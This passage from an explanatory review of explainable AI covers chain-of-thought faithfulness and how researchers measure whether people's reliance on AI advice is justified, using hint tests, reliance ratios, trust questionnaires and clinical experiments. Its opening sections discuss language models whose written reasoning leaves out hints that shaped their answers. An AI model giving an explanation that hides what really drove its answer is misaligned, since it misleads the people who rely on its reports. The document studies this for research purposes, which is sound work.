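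Written reasoning on hard questions therefore seems closer to a real record of how the model reached its answer. Passages in which a model backtracked or suddenly realised something also appeared almost only in responses where the probe's prediction shifted a lot, which suggests that they reflected real changes in the model's processing. Anthropic, however, found that models acknowledged hints less often on harder questions. The two findings concern different kinds of faithfulness, because written reasoning can track a model's progress towards an answer and still omit an outside influence, such as a hint.

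Evidence from inside a model is also inconclusive. A probe shows that the answer can be predicted from the model's internal numbers, but this doesn't quite show that the model has finished using its reasoning. Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of the calculation, and that people needed hours to understand the results for a prompt of a few dozen words. Tracing a long chain of thought still takes a lot of resources, according to *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026). *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) adds that such results can depend heavily on how researchers disturb the model and which measure they use. But it also warns that a model could pass every test of its behaviour while its explanation never draws on the real cause, so researchers still need to look inside.

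### Whether a partial explanation can be enough

No short text could describe everything that happens in a large model. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test therefore confuses unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning. They tested three small language models, and in every setting at least 80% of the reasoning texts failed the hint test. When they replaced each failed text with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% of cases in one. In those cases, the text had helped to produce the answer although it never mentioned the hint.

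They also had the models answer each question many times. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts by Google's Gemma 3 4B would mention the professor was close to 90%. Zaman and Srivastava take this as a sign that the single attempts were incomplete, not unfaithful. The figure is less reassuring than it sounds. If every attempt had the same chance *p* of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention would be

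1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁶

which reaches 90% when *p* is only about 13%. Somebody who reads one explanation would still miss the professor's influence most of the time. For the other two models the chance stayed below 50%, and for hints in metadata or visual marks, extra attempts made little difference.

Their more persuasive evidence is that part of a hint's effect on the answer passes through reasoning that doesn't mention it. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* likewise argues that such reasoning is often more than an excuse invented afterwards. Similarly, a loan officer who has heard a rumour about an applicant may read his file less charitably, write down three weaknesses and refuse him because of them. Those weaknesses did lead to the refusal, and he can dispute each of them, but he can't dispute the rumour, without which she might have overlooked all three.

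Whether her explanation is good enough depends on what it is used for. It helps the applicant correct an error in his file, but it gives him no reason to believe that the bank treats him like everybody else.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) calls an explanation faithful if it helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs, and finds that language models' explanations do help. This standard fits many practical needs, and a partial explanation can meet it. But the result depends on which related inputs are tested. If a biased model uses race and its explanation mentions only postcode, people who rely on the explanation will still predict most decisions correctly. The explanation will mislead them about two applicants from the same street who differ in race, and the test will reveal this only if it includes such a pair.

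Natarajan and colleagues want developers to state what each explanation method can be trusted for. They note that the papers introducing SHAP and counterfactual explanations describe the mathematics in detail but never define a limited set of uses. Critics then faulted both methods for failing to tell people how to act, although their inventors had not clearly claimed that they would. Developers could draw on the evidence above when writing such statements.

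| Explanation | What a developer could promise | What the reader should not conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | This model would approve the changed application | That the changed item weighed most, or that nothing improper mattered |
| Shapley values | The credits add up to the difference between this score and the score with no information about the applicant, under a stated rule for missing inputs | That changing an input would change the score by its credit |
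| Heat map | The method passed the scrambling test and found certain planted causes | That it would find a subtle or unexpected cause |
| Chain of thought | In tests, it acknowledged a stated share of certain kinds of hint | That an influence it doesn't mention played no part |

The promise about counterfactuals is the easiest to keep, because the bank can run the model again. The promise about chains of thought is the weakest, and an honest version would have to give a range, since Young's two procedures gave 75% and 95% for R1. Still, a reader has a strong reason to distrust an answer if the chain of thought attributes it to a leaked answer key, but only a weak reason to trust the answer if it doesn't.

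Developers can make stronger claims about an explanation if the system uses it to produce the answer. Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which a language model translates a question into a short program, and a computer then runs the program to get the answer. The program is a faithful account of how the computer got the answer, but the translation may misrepresent the question, as LinkQ's database queries sometimes did. The method suits sums and logic puzzles but is little help with a question that nobody knows how to write as a program, such as whether a gap in employment should count against an applicant.

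## How researchers measure whether trust is justified

People may trust the wrong decisions even when an explanation is faithful, so researchers also have to study how people use explanations. Most researchers ask participants how much they trust the system. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI measure it with questionnaires.

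As Miller argued, a rise in these ratings doesn't show that trust has become better justified unless we know how much trust the system deserved. If explanations raise trust in a sound loan model and in a deliberately damaged version of it by the same amount, they have made people more trusting without helping them judge which model deserves trust.

Experiments need to include systems of different quality. In one design that Miller describes, people get to know a better and a worse system, then choose which one will do each new task, before seeing its answer. If an explanation method works, they should pick the better system more often.

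### The standard experiment

In most experiments, people see the system's answer before they choose. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance, and 20 of them used some version of this procedure:

1. The participant decides a case alone.
2. She sees the system's advice. A random share of participants also see an explanation.
3. She decides again and may change her answer.
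4. The researchers compare her two answers and the advice with the correct answer.

The AI's advice has to be wrong sometimes, or accepting it would always be the right choice. Researchers also need to record each person's decision before showing them the advice, because people and systems often agree anyway. If a loan officer had already decided to approve an application, her approval after the model recommends it is not evidence that she relied on the model.

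Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) used this procedure to test LIME explanations in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. They asked 200 people to judge whether each of 16 hotel reviews was genuine or fake. Everyone saw the system's prediction for each review, and half the participants also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced it most.

Asking people to decide before they see the AI's advice changes the task, as Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge. Commitment to their first answer, or having thought harder about the case, could make people less likely to accept the advice. A radiologist who sees the AI's finding together with the scan may therefore behave differently from the participants in these experiments.

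Results may also depend on whether people see the AI's answer before deciding to rely on it. In *Modeling Reliance on XAI Indicating Its Purpose and Attention* (Maehigashi, Fukuchi and Yamada, 2023), participants judged from photographs whether someone was obese or drowsy. Some chose whether to leave each photograph to the AI before seeing its answer, while others saw the answer and then accepted or rejected it. The first choice depends on trust in the system as a whole, and the second on trust in a single output. Ferrario and Loi's argument against explanations was stronger for trust in the whole system, so the two designs could give different results for the same explanation.

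### Stakes, errors, participants and comparison groups

Schemmer and colleagues paid participants 12 cents for each correct answer, so a perfect score added €1.92 to a basic payment of €5.83. Miller considers such bonuses enough to measure trust, because even small sums affect people's choices in online games, but he warns against applying the results to high-stakes decisions. Other researchers ask participants to imagine the danger. *Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust* describes an experiment in which 410 people pretended to gather mushrooms for a stew, choosing among species with known lookalikes with help from an identification app.

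The error rate can be just as artificial. Schemmer and colleagues' system was 86% accurate, but they selected reviews so that it was wrong on half of those participants saw, which gave them more wrong advice to study. Buijsman's example of people who ignored good advice about hotel reviews comes from this experiment, but the advice participants received was no more accurate overall than random guessing.

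Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 recruited laypeople and seven used simulated AI. Most people do little better than guessing when they try to spot fake hotel reviews, so they have little knowledge for judging a word that an explanation highlights. Explanations that fail to help them might still help a fraud investigator.

Finally, the comparison group should receive the same advice without an explanation. The mushroom researchers gave everyone the app's predictions but divided people into four groups, which received explanations of individual predictions, a general introduction to how the AI worked, both, or neither. If the comparison group had received no predictions, any benefit of the advice would have looked like a benefit of the explanations.

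### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer and colleagues measure reliance with two ratios, both based on cases in which the person's first answer and the AI's advice differ:

- **Relative AI reliance:** of the cases in which only the AI was right, the share in which the person switched to its answer.
- **Relative self-reliance:** of the cases in which only the person was right, the share in which she kept her answer.

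A perfect score on each ratio is 1. The ratios resemble justified positive and negative trust, but they measure people's decisions rather than their predictions of what the system will do.

This example uses invented numbers for 100 yes-or-no loan decisions, on the assumption that people keep their answer when the AI agrees with it.

| First answer and advice | Cases | Right in the end, without explanations | Right in the end, with explanations |
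|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Only the AI right | 30 | 15 | 21 |
| Only the person right | 12 | 9 | 6 |
| Both wrong | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **100** | **74** | **77** |
| **Relative AI reliance** | | 15/30 = 0.50 | 21/30 = 0.70 |
| **Relative self-reliance** | | 9/12 = 0.75 | 6/12 = 0.50 |

Explanations raised accuracy by three percentage points, but only because people deferred to the AI more. They switched to its answer in 27 of the 42 disagreements, compared with 18 without explanations. This led them to accept six more correct recommendations but also three more wrong ones, so they became worse at rejecting wrong advice. They would have been right in 80 of 100 cases if they had always followed the AI.

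Switching to the AI's answer in nine more cases, chosen at random, would have worked almost as well as giving people explanations. Without explanations, people kept their own answer in 24 disagreements with the AI, which was right in 15 of them. Switching in a random nine of those 24 would, on average, correct about 5.6 decisions and make about 3.4 wrong, for a net gain of 2.25 correct decisions.

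Adding the two ratios shows how well people tell good advice from bad. Someone who switches at random in 40% of disagreements scores 0.40 and 0.60, which add up to 1, and any other rate of random switching gives the same sum. In the example, the sum falls from 1.25 to 1.20. It was about 1.01 for participants in Schemmer and colleagues' study who saw no explanations. They kept 72% of their correct answers when the advice was wrong, but also 70% of their wrong answers when the advice was correct.

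The error rate can decide whether an explanation looks helpful or harmful. Suppose the researchers in the example had selected cases so that the AI was wrong half the time, and people had switched at the same rates as before. Both would then be right in 31.25 cases out of 100, only the AI in 18.75, and only the person in 30. The number of right decisions would be:

- without explanations: 31.25 + 0.50 × 18.75 + 0.75 × 30 ≈ 63
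- with explanations: 31.25 + 0.70 × 18.75 + 0.50 × 30 ≈ 59

The same explanations and the same behaviour now lower accuracy by almost four points, because deferring costs more when the advice is worse.

Experiments have found patterns like the one in the example. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples produced higher relative AI reliance than feature attributions did, but lower relative self-reliance than giving no explanation. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations improved appropriate reliance overall but did not make people better at overriding wrong advice.

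Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the pair achieves complementarity, beating both the person and the AI alone. In terms of the two ratios, the pair beats the AI if:

relative self-reliance × cases only she got right > (1 − relative AI reliance) × cases only the AI got right

With explanations, the left side is 0.50 × 12 = 6 and the right side is 0.30 × 30 = 9, so the pair falls three decisions short of the AI's 80.

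Other researchers count overreliance more broadly. According to Raees and Papangelis, ten of the 22 studies included every case in which someone's final answer agreed with wrong advice, even if that person had already made the same mistake alone. By that measure, overreliance in the example rises from 11 of 20 cases to 14 of 20. The narrower measure, which counts only cases in which the advice changed a right answer, rises from 3 of 12 to 6 of 12. Published rates of overreliance are therefore hard to compare unless the studies define it the same way.

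The ratios have practical limits too. Each of Schemmer and colleagues' participants received wrong advice on only eight reviews and was initially right on roughly half of them, so one person's self-reliance score rested on about four cases. The ratios also don't work for estimates, such as the price of a flat. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) explains that, for these, researchers can measure how far people move towards the advice. Someone who first estimates $800,000, sees the AI's figure of $1,000,000 and settles on $900,000 has moved half the distance. Researchers need to know the true price to judge whether that move was justified.

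### Comparing people with the best use of their information

To score 1 on both ratios in the example, people would have to make 92 right decisions, one for every case where either they or the AI had been right. They could do that only if something in each case revealed whose answer to choose. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more realistic standard, which is how well a perfectly rational decision-maker would do with the same information when choosing between the person's answer and the AI's in each case.

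Suppose the loan officer can see whether each applicant is salaried or self-employed, and the 42 disagreements divide like this:

| Applicant | Disagreements | AI right | Officer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried | 27 | 24 | 3 |
| Self-employed | 15 | 6 | 9 |

The rational decision-maker follows the AI for salaried applicants and the officer for self-employed ones. This gives 24 + 9 = 33 right decisions where the two disagree and 83 overall. Guo and colleagues compare this benchmark with a baseline, the score from always following whichever of the two is better on average. Here the baseline is the AI's 80, so good judgment about individual cases can add only three right decisions.

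Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, while discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. Researchers separate the two by calculating the best score possible for someone who follows the AI exactly as often as the participants did.

Without explanations, that means 18 times. The rational decision-maker would use all 18 on salaried applicants and expect the AI to be right about 16 of them. The officer's own answers would be right for one of the nine other salaried applicants and nine of the self-employed ones, so the total is 50 + 16 + 1 + 9 = 76.

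| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Best score with this information | 83 | 83 |
| Best score when following the AI as often as people did | 76 | 83 |
| People's actual score | 74 | 77 |
| **Reliance loss** | **7** | **0** |
| **Discrimination loss** | **2** | **6** |

With explanations, people followed the AI the ideal number of times, 27, but often in the wrong cases. The simpler measures conflict here. People did worse than the AI alone, which suggests they relied on it too little, but they accepted half of the wrong advice that could mislead them, which suggests they relied on it too much. Guo and colleagues point out the same contradiction in published experiments. The two losses also need different remedies. Telling officers the model's overall accuracy might reduce reliance loss, but to reduce discrimination loss, officers would have to learn that the model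 does badly with self-employed applicants.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed three earlier experiments. In one by Bansal and colleagues, people answering law school admission questions followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of their loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In a hotel-review experiment by Lai and Tan, the AI was so much better than the participants that the benchmark was barely above the baseline, so no explanation could have made people and the AI together much better than the AI alone. In the third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, participants predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who decided before seeing the AI's advice had a lower reliance loss than those who saw it immediately, but a slightly higher discrimination loss.

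This approach can also give serious mistakes more weight, so that a missed cancer counts for more than a false alarm. But it assumes the rational decision-maker knows how often the person and the AI are right on each kind of case, which real participants rarely know. An officer who reasons well may still fall short of the benchmark because nobody told her about the model's weakness. The benchmark is also hard to calculate when every case is different, as with written reviews. In their main analysis, Guo and colleagues assume the rational decision-maker knows whose answer is right in each case, which would give 92 in the loan example and can exaggerate the room for improvement. They reached the same conclusions with a more cautious method that groups similar cases.

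### What trust questionnaires add

Researchers most often measure trust in AI with a questionnaire that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000 for automated systems in general. People rate 12 statements, seven expressing trust and five expressing distrust, on a scale from 1 to 7. Scharowski and colleagues tested the questionnaire on 1,485 people who watched videos of a chatbot and a self-driving car. Each person saw one system perform well and the other perform badly.

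| Video | Average trust | Average distrust |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot gives correct answers | 4.57 | 2.31 |
| Chatbot gives wrong answers | 2.00 | 4.81 |
| Car drives safely | 4.10 | 2.90 |
| Car seems not to slow down for a pedestrian | 2.06 | 4.95 |

The ratings changed with the system's trustworthiness, as Jacovi and Miller's causal test requires. But the chatbot's failures were easy to see. For example, it said the sky was brown. A loan model's errors are seldom so obvious. The participants also only watched, so the study couldn't compare their ratings with their reliance.

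Researchers often combine the 12 ratings into one score, but Scharowski and colleagues found that separate scores for trust and distrust fitted the data better. Someone who has never used a chatbot and someone who trusts its poems but distrusts its references might both get a middling combined score, although the second person has much better grounds for her attitude. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge that the split between trust and distrust could also arise because people respond differently to negatively worded statements.

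Ratings predict behaviour only moderately well. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.425 between how much people said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its advice. Squaring this shows that self-reports accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of research on user trust, notes several studies in which ratings and behaviour diverged.

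In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, explanations raised relative AI reliance from 30% to 39%, but average reported trust was about the same without them (4.45) as with them (4.40). A trust questionnaire alone would not have detected the change. People who reported more trust followed more of the correct advice but rejected less of the wrong advice, so higher trust ratings went with more deference to the AI rather than better judgment.

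Questionnaires are still the better measure of trust itself, as *Trust and Reliance in XAI* argues. Behaviour alone also can't show whether trust is justified, because it doesn't reveal people's reasons. Suppose two officers reject the same wrong recommendation, one because she notices that the model used an old salary figure and the other because she dislikes computers. They get the same self-reliance score, but only the first has a good reason for her distrust. To learn the difference, researchers have to ask, as Ribeiro and colleagues did when they had students name the cues the wolf classifier might be using.

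## Do explanations help people tell right decisions from wrong ones?

One small experiment can easily mislead, so researchers pool the results of many in meta-analyses. Two recent meta-analyses cover explainable AI, one on how much people trust a system and the other on how often they decide correctly.

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.20 between a system's explainability and people's trust in it. They call this moderate in the abstract but weak in the text, and it is weak on the paper's own scale. Squaring the correlation shows that explainability accounted for only about 4% of the variation in trust.

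Miller's objection to trust ratings also applies here, because two-thirds of the studies measured trust with questionnaires and the pooled figure doesn't separate systems that deserved trust from systems that didn't. An ideal explanation method would raise trust in good models and lower it in bad ones, so its average effect could be zero if researchers tested it on equal numbers of each.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis of 27 articles on tasks with right and wrong answers. It gives performance differences in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's scores vary. The last column below converts each difference to the chance that a random person who saw explanations did better than a random person who didn't, assuming scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups.

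| AI with explanations compared with | Difference | Chance of doing better |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 0.52 | 64% |
| AI without explanations, all studies | 0.09 | 53% |
| AI without explanations, studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 (not significant) | 51% |
| AI without explanations, studies at high risk of bias | 0.28 | 58% |

People clearly decide better with explained advice than with no help, but most of the benefit seems to come from the advice itself. The weakest studies reported the largest gains from explanations. Their faults included unclear random assignment and dropping participants after the experiment began. Without the studies at high risk of bias, the average gain from explanations falls to 0.07 and is no longer statistically significant.

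No type of explanation clearly did better than the others. The gain was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but these differences could easily be due to chance. Haag left out experiments in which people predict a model's answers, so the gains from X-ToM would not count here. Most of the explanations were post-hoc, so we can learn little from the results about readable models.

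An average accuracy gain near zero could mean that explanations change nothing, or that they improve people's decisions when the AI is right and worsen them when it is wrong. Suppose a system is right in 80% of cases, and explanations raise people's accuracy by 2 percentage points in those cases but lower it by 8 points in the others. The effects cancel out, since 0.8 × 2 = 0.2 × 8, but people miss more of the system's errors. Researchers can detect this only by analysing right and wrong advice separately.

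### What happens when the advice is wrong

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) was among the first large-scale studies of this question. In nearly all the earlier studies that credited explanations with improving decisions, the AI alone did better than people did with its help. In a study of fake hotel reviews, for example, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with an AI that explained itself, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time. People may therefore have improved by deferring to the AI more often rather than by judging better.

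Bansal and colleagues chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people working alone. Their 1,626 participants either judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or answered logic questions from the law school admission test. On the reviews, the AI was right 84% of the time and people earned a bonus for exceeding 90%, so they could not earn it by copying the AI.

On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time on their own and 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence. When LIME also highlighted the most influential words, they were right 88% of the time. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on the other tasks either. Highlighting phrases that one of the researchers picked by hand worked no better than highlighting the words LIME chose.

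The averages combined opposite effects. Explaining the AI's answer tended to raise people's accuracy when the answer was right. When it was wrong, explanations lowered accuracy on the beer reviews and the law school questions but raised it by 5% on the book reviews. Most people could easily see the AI's mistakes on the book reviews, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that this taught them to rely on it less. Mistakes were much harder to see on the law school questions. The researchers had written an argument for every option the AI might choose, so people read a sensible argument even when the AI was wrong.

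There are three main accounts of why explanations help so little on average. Explanations may persuade people to accept advice whether or not it is right. People may hardly read them. Or the experiments may have given people little chance of spotting the AI's errors, because the AI was far better at the task than they were or because nothing in the explanation pointed to the error.

Each of these accounts leads to a different prediction. If explanations persuade, people should follow more right advice and more wrong advice. If people hardly read them, explanations should have little effect on how often people follow either kind. If the experiments gave people little to find, explanations should start helping them tell right advice from wrong once they contain a clue the reader can recognise.

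### Explanations that persuade

Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, put such clues into their explanations. They asked 218 people to rate, from 0 to 100%, how well six applicants suited a job as an insurance and finance clerk. Everyone saw each applicant's CV and an algorithm's rating, which was accurate for three applicants and 40 percentage points too low for the other three.

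Half the participants also saw bar charts showing how much work experience, education, grades, and computer and English skills counted for or against each applicant. The charts for the bad ratings contained the mistake. For example, one showed English skills counting against an applicant whose CV described fluent English.

People noticed that something was wrong with the bad ratings. They found them more surprising than the accurate ones and trusted the algorithm less. Their own ratings differed from the bad ones by 27 points on average, compared with 15 points for the accurate ones. But the charts didn't help them notice. People who saw charts were no more surprised by the bad ratings than people who didn't, and their own ratings stayed closer to the bad ones. They also felt they understood the algorithm better.

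Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that merely offering an explanation may make a system seem trustworthy, or that people follow advice more closely when they feel they understand it. The evidence is tentative because they had predicted the opposite and found the effect in an exploratory analysis. Persuasion also doesn't fully explain the results. It should have moved people closer to the accurate ratings too, but the charts made no significant difference for those ratings.

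A larger experiment tested whether people would still defer to an AI when they knew what it had missed. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) had 752 people act as hiring managers and paid them for each correct decision. A hidden formula determined the right decision from each candidate's education, experience and personality fit, with personality fit counting most. Participants and the AI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, could learn from the same ten past decisions.

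For the first 20 candidates, neither the participants nor the AI knew the personality ratings. For the next 20, the participants saw these ratings, and the researchers told them that the AI could not. Each participant decided before and after seeing the AI's recommendation. Some saw only the recommendation, while others also saw a short or long version of the AI's reasoning.

| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Long reasoning |
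|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreed with the AI, participants knew more | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy gained once participants knew more | 18.2% | 16.2% | 15.0% |

When participants knew more than the AI, seeing its reasoning made them agree with it about four percentage points more often. The reasoning could not have taken personality into account, so it gave them no grounds to set their own knowledge aside. A long version with three lines of argument had almost the same effect as a brief version with one, which suggests that the presence of reasoning mattered more than the amount.

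The accuracy figures are harder to interpret because each one measures how much a group's accuracy changed between the two halves of the experiment. Seeing the reasoning had modestly improved accuracy in the first half, when deferring to the AI was sensible, which left the groups that saw it less room to improve. So the figures don't prove that people who saw the reasoning ended up less accurate. The higher rate of agreement is better evidence that the reasoning persuaded them.

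### Explanations that people barely read

As a routine attention check in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) hid an instruction in one explanation telling readers to choose the clearly wrong answer. Of the people who saw that explanation, 87% failed to follow the instruction. Across the whole experiment, people spent less than five seconds on the AI's explanation in 44.8% of cases.

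People probably read more than the hidden instruction test suggests. The instruction appeared in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with every participant's initial choice, so they had little reason to look further. In general, people took about half as long to make their final decision when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. Some participants may also have read the instruction but refused to give an answer they knew was wrong.

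People are least likely to study an explanation when they already agree with the AI's answer. This saves time, but it is risky when the person and the AI have made the same mistake, which the explanation might reveal. In only 0.68% of cases, participants abandoned an answer that the AI had supported.

Participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, with help from an AI that was right in 73% of cases. Some participants saw no explanation. Others saw how much each fact about the student had influenced the AI, shown as highlighting on the student's data, a bar chart or text. The 283 people in the analysis were right 65.5% of the time at first and 72.3% after seeing the AI's advice.

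| When the AI disagreed with them | Switched to the AI when it was right | Switched to the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 48% | 34% |
| New to AI, text explanation | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Experienced with AI, text explanation | 51.1% | 36.9% |
| Experienced with AI, bar chart | 53.0% | 59.0% |

Overall, people could tell good advice from bad somewhat. But those who were new to AI and were given text explanations followed wrong advice almost as often as right advice, so the sum of their two reliance ratios was barely higher than random switching would give. They probably read the text, because people took about four times as long to make their final decision with text as with no explanation. Persuasion therefore explains people's reliance on the AI better than inattention does when they initially disagree with it, though inattention may explain their reliance when they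 already agree.

The figures for these smaller groups are only suggestive, since Spillner and colleagues didn't test whether the differences between them were statistically significant. They also collected the data on text and bar charts in a second round with a different AI, so comparisons with the group that saw no explanation may partly reflect the change of AI.

Professionals can overlook clues too. The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make the logic of medical AI as transparent as possible, so that clinicians can review it. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether transparency would protect patients from a faulty model. They asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants what had caused patients' respiratory failure, based on short case reports with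 chest X-rays. The possible causes were pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

Each clinician saw some predictions from a standard model and some from a deliberately biased one. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model rated pneumonia as highly likely in any patient aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%.

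| Model | Change in accuracy without heat maps | Change in accuracy with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the heat maps, clinicians regained only about 2.3 of the 11.3 points they lost to the biased models, which was not statistically significant. The true effect could plausibly range from a further loss of 2.7 points to a recovery of 7.2. Clinicians who saw the heat maps still did much worse with a biased model than with no AI.

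The heat maps made the biased models slightly less harmful, but they should have made them more harmful if they had persuaded clinicians. It seems more likely that clinicians ignored the heat maps or did not see what they implied. Sarah Jabbour favours the second possibility, saying that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it communicates. A doctor who sees highlighted bones still has to work out that the model is estimating the patient's age. The students in Ribeiro and colleagues' wolf experiment were better at recognising such a cue, but they only had to judge the classifier, not diagnose a patient.

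Heat maps also added little in a study of 35 neurosurgeons, described in the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*. Reading 25 brain scans, the surgeons were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% accurate with AI predictions and 88.5% accurate when they also had heat maps. The gain from heat maps was not statistically significant, and practice may account for part of it because the surgeons always completed the three conditions in that order.

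### Experiments with little to find

Some experiments can't show whether explanations help people spot wrong AI advice, because all the advice participants receive is correct. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, for example, tested explanations only alongside correct advice, so its results can't show whether participants judged the advice better or just followed it more often.

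But some results were disappointing even when there was something to find. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, the AI and the participants were about equally accurate, so there was room to do better than either alone. Hunsicker and colleagues' bar charts and the heat maps for the biased medical models also contained visible signs of the fault.

*AI Trust* (de Brito Duarte, Correia and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which people responded to explanations roughly as they should. LIME seemed to leave behaviour unchanged on average, but the separate results for a good and a poor system are more encouraging.

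One study recruited 215 people, of whom 211 passed the attention checks, to play a game about eating edible mushrooms and avoiding poisonous ones. Each person played two rounds of 12 mushrooms, one with an AI that was 96% accurate in testing and one with an AI that was 60% accurate. Participants saw LIME explanations, counterfactuals or no explanation. After each choice, they learned whether it was good.

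| Explanation | Followed the good system | Followed the poor system |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 84% |
| Counterfactual | 84% | 81% |
| LIME | 93% | 75% |

Without explanations, people followed a good system and a poor one equally often. With LIME explanations, they followed the good system on about two more mushrooms out of twelve than the poor one, so their reliance depended on the system's quality, as Jacovi and Miller's causal test requires.

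Their stated trust distinguished less well between the two systems. LIME raised it by a similar amount for both, about half a point on a scale from 0 to 7. The abstract of *AI Trust* warns that explanations seem to cause overreliance when a system may be poor. The trust ratings fit that warning, but people shown LIME followed the poor system less often than the other participants did.

The overall rates don't show whether people rejected more of the wrong advice in particular or more advice in general. De Brito Duarte and colleagues suggest that LIME conveyed how uncertain each prediction was, so the explanations may have helped for a reason that has little to do with how the model reasoned. If so, a simple confidence figure might have helped just as much, as it did with the beer reviews.

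Explanations may be more useful when they describe the quality of the answer. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed people pairs of AI-written answers to the same question. One answer was based on relevant documents that covered the topic well, and the other on less relevant documents or only on what the language model had learned in training. People chose the answer they trusted more, then chose again after reading explanations that gave an answer's sources or pointed out what it had missed. Some explanations stated that an answer had no traceable source.

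People preferred the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons before they saw explanations and in 165 afterwards. This supports the idea that many other explanations fail because they contain too little evidence about whether the answer is right. For instance, a list of influential words doesn't show whether a claim has a source.

But these explanations came close to telling people which answer was better, and the researchers made sure they were true. A company might be less willing to warn its customers that an answer had no source. The sample was also very small, with six of the 21 participants making 180 of the 300 comparisons. Everyone had explanations when choosing a second time, so some of the change may have come from looking at the answers again.

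Haag proposes another account, based on cognitive fit theory, in which people decide better when the form of the information suits the task. A counterfactual might help someone learn how a system responds to changes but slow down someone who only has to classify a case. The theory could explain why Wang and colleagues' graphs helped people with verbal puzzles but not with visual ones.

There is less evidence that fit between explanation and task accounts for the different results in the meta-analysis, because Haag didn't measure how well each explanation suited its task. When Haag removed five unusual results from the 68 comparisons of AI with and without explanations, most of the variation beyond chance disappeared, and the average gain was still only 0.10. If explanations had suited some of these tasks much better than others, their effects should have varied more.

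## When can a person check an explanation?

Someone who suspects that an AI's answer is wrong still has to check it. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they help people verify the answer, which in practice means making it easier to check than to work out from scratch. Most explanations don't do this, which would account for how little they improve accuracy on average.

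### Checking an answer without solving the problem

Fok and Weld's main example is a maze. An AI claims that there is a way through and marks the route. Without the route, a person would have to solve the maze herself to check the claim, but with it she only has to see whether the line reaches the exit without crossing a wall. They compare this to NP-complete problems in computer science, which can take extremely long to solve even though a proposed solution can be checked quickly.

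A heat map on a lung scan is different, because if an AI reports cancer and highlights part of the lung, the doctor still has to decide whether the tissue there is cancerous. The heat map is more useful if it highlights a mark outside the lung, because then she knows something has gone wrong. Fok and Weld think such obvious faults are rare, since an AI often makes mistakes for believable reasons. Even when the highlighting is absurd, the diagnosis could be correct, so the doctor would still have to read the scan from the beginning.

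Even with a marked route, a person can answer only some questions. If the route crosses a wall, it fails, but there may be another way out. A valid route to one exit also doesn't show that this exit is the nearest.

When people can check answers, even a poor AI can help them. Suppose someone sorting images into 1,000 categories is right 80% of the time, the AI is right only 10% of the time, and she can always tell when it is right. She accepts its correct answers and does the rest herself:

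0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.82

Fok and Weld also conclude that faithfulness matters less than verifiability for a single decision. If the AI guessed a maze's exit and drew the route afterwards, the route would still prove that the exit can be reached, but it would give no reason to trust the AI's next guess.

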